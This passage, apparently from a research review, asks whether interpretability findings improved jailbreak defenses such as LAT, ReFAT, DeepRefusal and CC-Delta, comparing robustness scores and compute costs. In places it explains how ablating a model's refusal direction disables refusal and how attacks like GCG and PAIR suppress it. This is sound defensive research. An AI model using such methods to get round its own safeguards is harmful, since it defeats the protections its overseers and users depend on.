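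Some reasons for using LAT don't depend on interpretability. Casper (2024), in the talk *Generalized Adversarial Training and Testing*, presented it as a stress test. Engineers may design a building to carry five times the load it will ever face, and small changes to a model's activations or weights could serve as the excess load. This argument doesn't require knowing what hidden layers represent. Hubinger's 2019 proposal needed interpretability more than LAT does, because it relied on an overseer that had to look inside the model, whereas LAT uses gradient search instead.

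Interpretability findings determined few of the design choices. Gradient search finds the perturbation, and Sheshadri and colleagues used trial and error to choose its size and the layers where it is applied. They did not need to identify a feature or a circuit.

Researchers who tested LAT write that their results "support but do not yet confirm" the hypothesis that LAT removes harmful circuitry. The evidence is behavioral, and a model that has lost a capability can look the same in a jailbreak test as one that suppresses it more thoroughly. Relearning tests are better at telling the two apart, and LAT helped only somewhat in those tests. To confirm the hypothesis, researchers would have to identify the components that produce a harmful behavior before training, then show that those components can no longer produce it afterward.

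Sheshadri and colleagues left interpretability-guided attacks to future work. They speculated that one perturbation shared by many prompts might be easier to interpret than a separate one for each prompt, and might better target the mechanisms that matter most. ReFAT, which came out later that year, uses a shared perturbation.

### The case for ReFAT and DeepRefusal

Interpretability played a much more direct part in ReFAT and DeepRefusal. Both remove the refusal direction that Arditi and colleagues found, so neither could exist in its present form without that finding or an equivalent one. Arditi and colleagues were trying to understand refusal, and they used the direction to disable it. Within months, others used the same result to build a defense.

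The order in which Yu and colleagues worked also strengthens the case. They first studied how four kinds of jailbreak change a model's activations, and concluded that all four suppress the refusal direction. If that is right, training a model to refuse without the direction should protect it against jailbreaks in general, including ones it has never seen. This prediction could easily have failed, but models trained with ReFAT on plain harmful requests resisted GCG and PAIR far better than models trained on the same requests without ablation. GCG's strings of odd tokens look little like PAIR's fluent rewrites, so a shared internal effect is an attractive explanation for the resistance to both. Yu and colleagues conclude that their work shows mechanistic interpretability's potential to make AI systems more transparent and reliable.

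*Beyond Surface Alignment* calls DeepRefusal "a strong example of how interpretability research can enhance safety alignment". The paper has good evidence that removing the refusal direction during training helps, since adding this step to training with harmful prefixes greatly reduced the success of GCG and CodeAttack.

The finding also guided parts of DeepRefusal's design. Its developers used Arditi and colleagues' selection criteria to choose a direction, and those criteria led them to keep it fixed during training.

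ReFAT removes a direction found through interpretability, but Yu and colleagues' analysis had less influence on the method's details. Although the analysis favored directions from the last few layers, the team chose after trial runs to remove the direction from most layers, and tuned how often to remove it. The training procedure also leaves out the harmless average, which the analysis had shown to matter.

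### Which controls would test the finding's value

Removing the refusal direction during training works better than removing nothing, but some other disturbance might have worked as well. Three controls would help.

| Control | What it would show | Has anyone tried it? |
|---|---|---|
| Train with a random or unrelated direction removed | Whether it has to be the refusal direction | Only on models that were not in training |
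| Train with directions found by gradient search | Whether a search finds something as good or better | Only in comparisons between whole methods |
| Give both methods the same compute | Whether the savings can buy extra robustness | No |

Removing random directions at inference has little effect on most models. *Fast Multi-dimensional Refusal Subspaces via RFM-AGOP* (2026) reports that removing up to ten of them left the refusal rates of Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-14B unchanged, whereas removing the difference-in-means direction from Qwen2.5-7B raised the attack success rate from 1% to 65%. In the smallest model, Qwen3-1.7B, however, removing random directions raised the attack success rate from 22% to 45%, compared with 80% when the refusal direction was removed. Training a model that small with random directions removed might therefore make it somewhat more robust, so this control is worth running,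 even though training with the refusal direction removed would probably work better.

The closest thing to such a control in training is a DeepRefusal experiment that used less carefully selected directions. CodeAttack succeeded on 6.7% of requests when each layer had its own direction and on 7.5% when training recomputed the directions. The rate was 0.2% for the standard version and 46.7% without removal, so most of the protection against CodeAttack did not depend on selecting the direction well.

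Protection against GCG did depend on which direction was removed, because removing a separate direction at each layer worked worse than training with no removal at all. But all of the directions tested were differences between harmful and harmless prompts, so the experiment provides little evidence about the effect of removing an unrelated direction.

### Learned directions against the refusal direction

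Chen and colleagues provide the best comparison with gradient search, because they applied each method to the same base models with the same LoRA configuration. The table shows their StrongREJECT scores, averaged over seven attacks, on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Model | Undefended | LAT | ReFAT | DeepRefusal | Target-free LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 29.4 | 10.2 | 8.9 | 9.0 | 4.1 |
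| Llama-3-8B | 15.7 | 6.6 | 7.2 | 6.7 | 4.2 |
| Mistral-7B | 50.8 | 12.7 | 12.1 | 11.9 | 5.3 |

LAT and ReFAT make models about equally robust, although LAT scored better in Brugere and colleagues' re-test. Chen and colleagues' evidence suggests that training with the refusal direction makes a model as robust as gradient search does, with less computation and less over-refusal.

Target-free LAT did better than ReFAT and DeepRefusal against every attack on every model, even though the search that finds its directions uses no information about refusal. This may count against the claim that the refusal direction is the right thing to remove, but the advantage could also come from training against 64 directions, where the other methods use one at a time, or from perturbing harmless prompts, which ReFAT does not do. A fairer test would use the same training procedure throughout and compare the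 refusal direction with a single learned direction, or several independent refusal directions with an equal number of learned ones. Chen and colleagues' controlled experiment includes neither a refusal-direction version nor a random-direction version.

An interpretability finding settled a design choice in target-free LAT. Chen and colleagues perturb layer 10 and measure the effect at layer 20 because earlier research had found that shallow layers mainly encode meaning, while decisions about behavior emerge in deeper ones. They report how the results vary with the number of directions, their strength and the batch size, but not with the choice of layers, so it is unclear whether the finding improved the method.

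### Is the refusal direction mainly a way to save compute?

If the refusal direction only matches gradient search on robustness, its main contribution may be that it takes less computation. Chen and colleagues measured 0.24 seconds to construct ReFAT's perturbation and 0.85 seconds for one of LAT's, and ReFAT reuses its perturbation for every harmful request over several steps. That saving is a real benefit, and it came from knowing something about the model.

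ReFAT's time saving is less clear compared with target-free LAT. Chen and colleagues report 0.012 seconds per direction, so a set of 64 takes about 0.77 seconds. Each set is used for 20 model updates, while ReFAT recomputes its refusal direction every four. On these timings, the learned directions take about 0.04 seconds per update, compared with 0.06 seconds for the refusal direction.

Counting the texts that the model has to process gives the opposite answer. Each search step applies 64 directions to 8 prompts, so ten steps with a forward and a backward pass take

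$$64 \times 8 \times 10 \times 2 = 10{,}240$$

passes, or 512 per update. These passes need to cover only the layers between 10 and 20, about a third of the model, which makes them equivalent to roughly 160 full passes. ReFAT needs 16. Chen and colleagues count a pass over all 64 copies as a single pass, although they acknowledge that it takes about 64 times the activation memory. Which method is cheaper in practice probably depends on the hardware.

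### A defense built on sparse autoencoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a tool that interpretability researchers use to break activations into more meaningful parts. A network seems to represent many more concepts than it has numbers in an activation, so each number takes part in many concepts at once. An SAE is a small separate network that rewrites an activation $h$ as a much longer list of feature strengths $z$, and then reconstructs $h$ from the list:

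$$z = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is a function that sets most of the strengths to zero. Training rewards accurate reconstruction with few active features, in the hope that each feature will then represent one recognizable concept. One public SAE for Llama-3.1-8B, whose activations have 4,096 numbers, has about 131,000 features.

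*Sparse Autoencoders are Capable LLM Jailbreak Mitigators* (Assogba, Cortellazzi and colleagues, 2026) introduces CC-Delta, a defense built with public SAEs, and compares it with LAT. CC-Delta changes activations while the model answers and leaves the weights alone.

1. Take 2,020 pairs, each with a harmful request and the same request inside one of five jailbreak templates.
2. Measure each SAE feature at the tokens of the request itself, with and without the template, and average over those tokens.
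3. Discard features that change in more than 95% of pairs, since these probably reflect the style of the templates.
4. Use a statistical test to keep features that shift consistently in one direction, and rank them by the size of the shift relative to its spread.
5. At deployment, push the top-ranked features back towards their values without the template.

The final step turns out not to need the SAE. Suppose that two of the selected features have the output directions $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, and that the defense raises the first by 2 and lowers the second by 1. The activation always changes by

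$$2(1, 0) - 1(0.6, 0.8) = (1.4, -0.8)$$

whatever it was before. Developers can compute this vector once and add it directly, which avoids a 13- to 29-fold slowdown of the steering step. The SAE's only role is to help choose the vector.

### CC-Delta compared with LAT

The table gives safety and utility scores in percent. Safety is 100 minus the average StrongREJECT score over 12 attacks. Utility is the average of MMLU, an instruction-following test (IFEval) and a fluency rating. The "limited" setting allows no utility measure to fall by more than 10 points, and the "unlimited" setting maximizes safety regardless of the loss in utility.

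| Model | Undefended | CC-Delta, limited | CC-Delta, unlimited | LAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 53.9 / 74.2 | 63.3 / 70.7 | 99.6 / 32.4 | 91.3 / 65.5 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 56.2 / 84.4 | 70.5 / 80.5 | 98.9 / 21.9 | 99.3 / 60.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67.5 / 84.2 | 74.1 / 80.3 | 99.3 / 31.2 | 99.8 / 35.9 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 53.3 / 84.7 | 70.4 / 79.5 | 99.2 / 36.5 | 79.5 / 83.1 |

LAT compared well with CC-Delta except on Llama-3.1-8B. On Qwen2.5-7B it beat the limited version of CC-Delta on both safety and utility, and on Gemma-2-2B it gained 28 points more safety but lost 5 points of utility. On Llama-3.1-8B, Assogba and colleagues report that intermediate settings of CC-Delta reached a similar level of safety to LAT with much better utility. They also point out that a developer can adjust CC-Delta after deployment, whereas a LAT model has a fixed balance between safety and utility.

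Their LAT run on Llama-3.1-8B clearly went wrong, since the model's fluency score fell from 99.8% to 31.6%. The cause might be the training objective they give, which rewards the model without limit for making the harmful answer less likely. CAT's away term does the same when it has no cut-offs, but Sheshadri and colleagues used a version in which the reward levels off.

LAT also had about twice as much training data, but CC-Delta's data included five of the 12 test attacks, applied to other requests, and LAT's included none of them.

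Assogba and colleagues come closer to testing whether the SAE itself helped than the work on ReFAT or DeepRefusal does. They compared CC-Delta with an ordinary steering method, Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA), using the same layer and training pairs. CAA adds the average difference between plain requests and jailbreak prompts to the activations, without an SAE. In the limited setting, CC-Delta's safety score was higher by 2.9 points on Gemma-2-2B, 0.4 on Gemma-2-9B, 6.7 on Llama-3.1-8B and 13.1 on Qwen2.5-7B. CC-Delta also did better than CAA against PAIR, which was not among the training attacks. CAA became ineffective when it compared only the request's own tokens, as CC-Delta does, so CC-Delta's advantage does not come from that step alone. On Llama-3.1-8B, using the SAE without the feature selection also did badly.

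This is decent evidence that an interpretability tool can improve a defense. It is weaker evidence that understanding a model helps, because the researchers selected features with a statistical test, typically tens or hundreds at a time, and didn't need to know what the features meant. Assogba and colleagues suggest that earlier attempts to steer with SAEs failed partly because they used only a handful of features and relied on automatically written descriptions of them.

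On Llama-3.1-8B, a much simpler defense beat CC-Delta in the limited setting on both safety and utility. It adds a reminder to the prompt that the model should behave responsibly, and it gave a safety score of 77.3% with no loss of utility. The other three models were safer but less useful with CC-Delta than with the reminder.

### Is a difference in means mechanistic interpretability?

*Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* (2025) describes mechanistic interpretability as reverse-engineering a network into components that people can understand. By that standard, the refusal direction is a modest result. Computing it takes two averages and a subtraction, and it does not explain how the model detects harm or how later layers turn the signal into a refusal. Arditi and colleagues also traced the effect of one adversarial suffix to eight attention heads, which is closer to reverse-engineering, but neither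 ReFAT nor DeepRefusal uses that finding.

Research on refusal directions can also be labelled representation engineering, which looks for directions that track a concept and uses them to steer a model without first explaining the computation. *Tracing the Dynamics of Refusal* (2026) traces the research to this tradition. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) takes a broader view of mechanistic interpretability and counts steering with such directions as an application of it. Yu and colleagues describe ReFAT as connecting adversarial training with representation engineering, but they also present its success as a success for mechanistic interpretability.

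The overlap led to a dispute over credit when the refusal direction first appeared online. A critic objected that earlier representation engineering work had already controlled refusal in a similar way. Arditi replied that making a model refuse is quite easy, and that the main result was a way to bypass refusal consistently while keeping the model coherent. The earlier team's public code had shown such a bypass for only one prompt on one model, and when Arditi's team tried adding the negative direction at particular layers, it did not work reliably. The defenses depend on this contribution because they need an intervention that disables refusal without wrecking the rest of the model.

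*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety, uses refusal to illustrate the difference between finding a useful direction and fully explaining a mechanism. Changing activations along the direction tests whether it affects refusal, but does not necessarily reveal the whole mechanism. It seems fair to credit ReFAT and DeepRefusal to interpretability in the broad sense that includes finding such directions. They provide little evidence about whether the more ambitious project of explaining a model's computation will be useful.

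More detailed interpretability work might have suggested a different defense. *Beyond I'm Sorry, I Can't* used SAEs to look for the features that cause refusal and found that some become active only when researchers remove others. If a model has such backups before any adversarial training, removing one direction will often leave some of them in place. A defense could instead remove whole groups of features that back each other up and train the model to refuse without them.

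### Who makes the argument

The explicit claims that these defenses show the practical value of interpretability come from the people who built them. Yu and colleagues make this claim for ReFAT, and *Beyond Surface Alignment* makes it for DeepRefusal. Assogba and colleagues make the narrower claim that SAEs trained for interpretability can serve as practical defenses without further training.

Nobody seems to have published the opposite argument using the same defenses. Chen and colleagues come closest, but they object to the narrow range of behavior that removing one direction produces, not to interpretability itself. The sharpest criticism comes from Wu and colleagues, whom Assogba and colleagues cite. They found in 2025 that even simple baselines steer language models better than SAEs do. CC-Delta's advantage over CAA is a partial answer to that result, but a very simple baseline, the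 reminder in the prompt, did better on Llama-3.1-8B.
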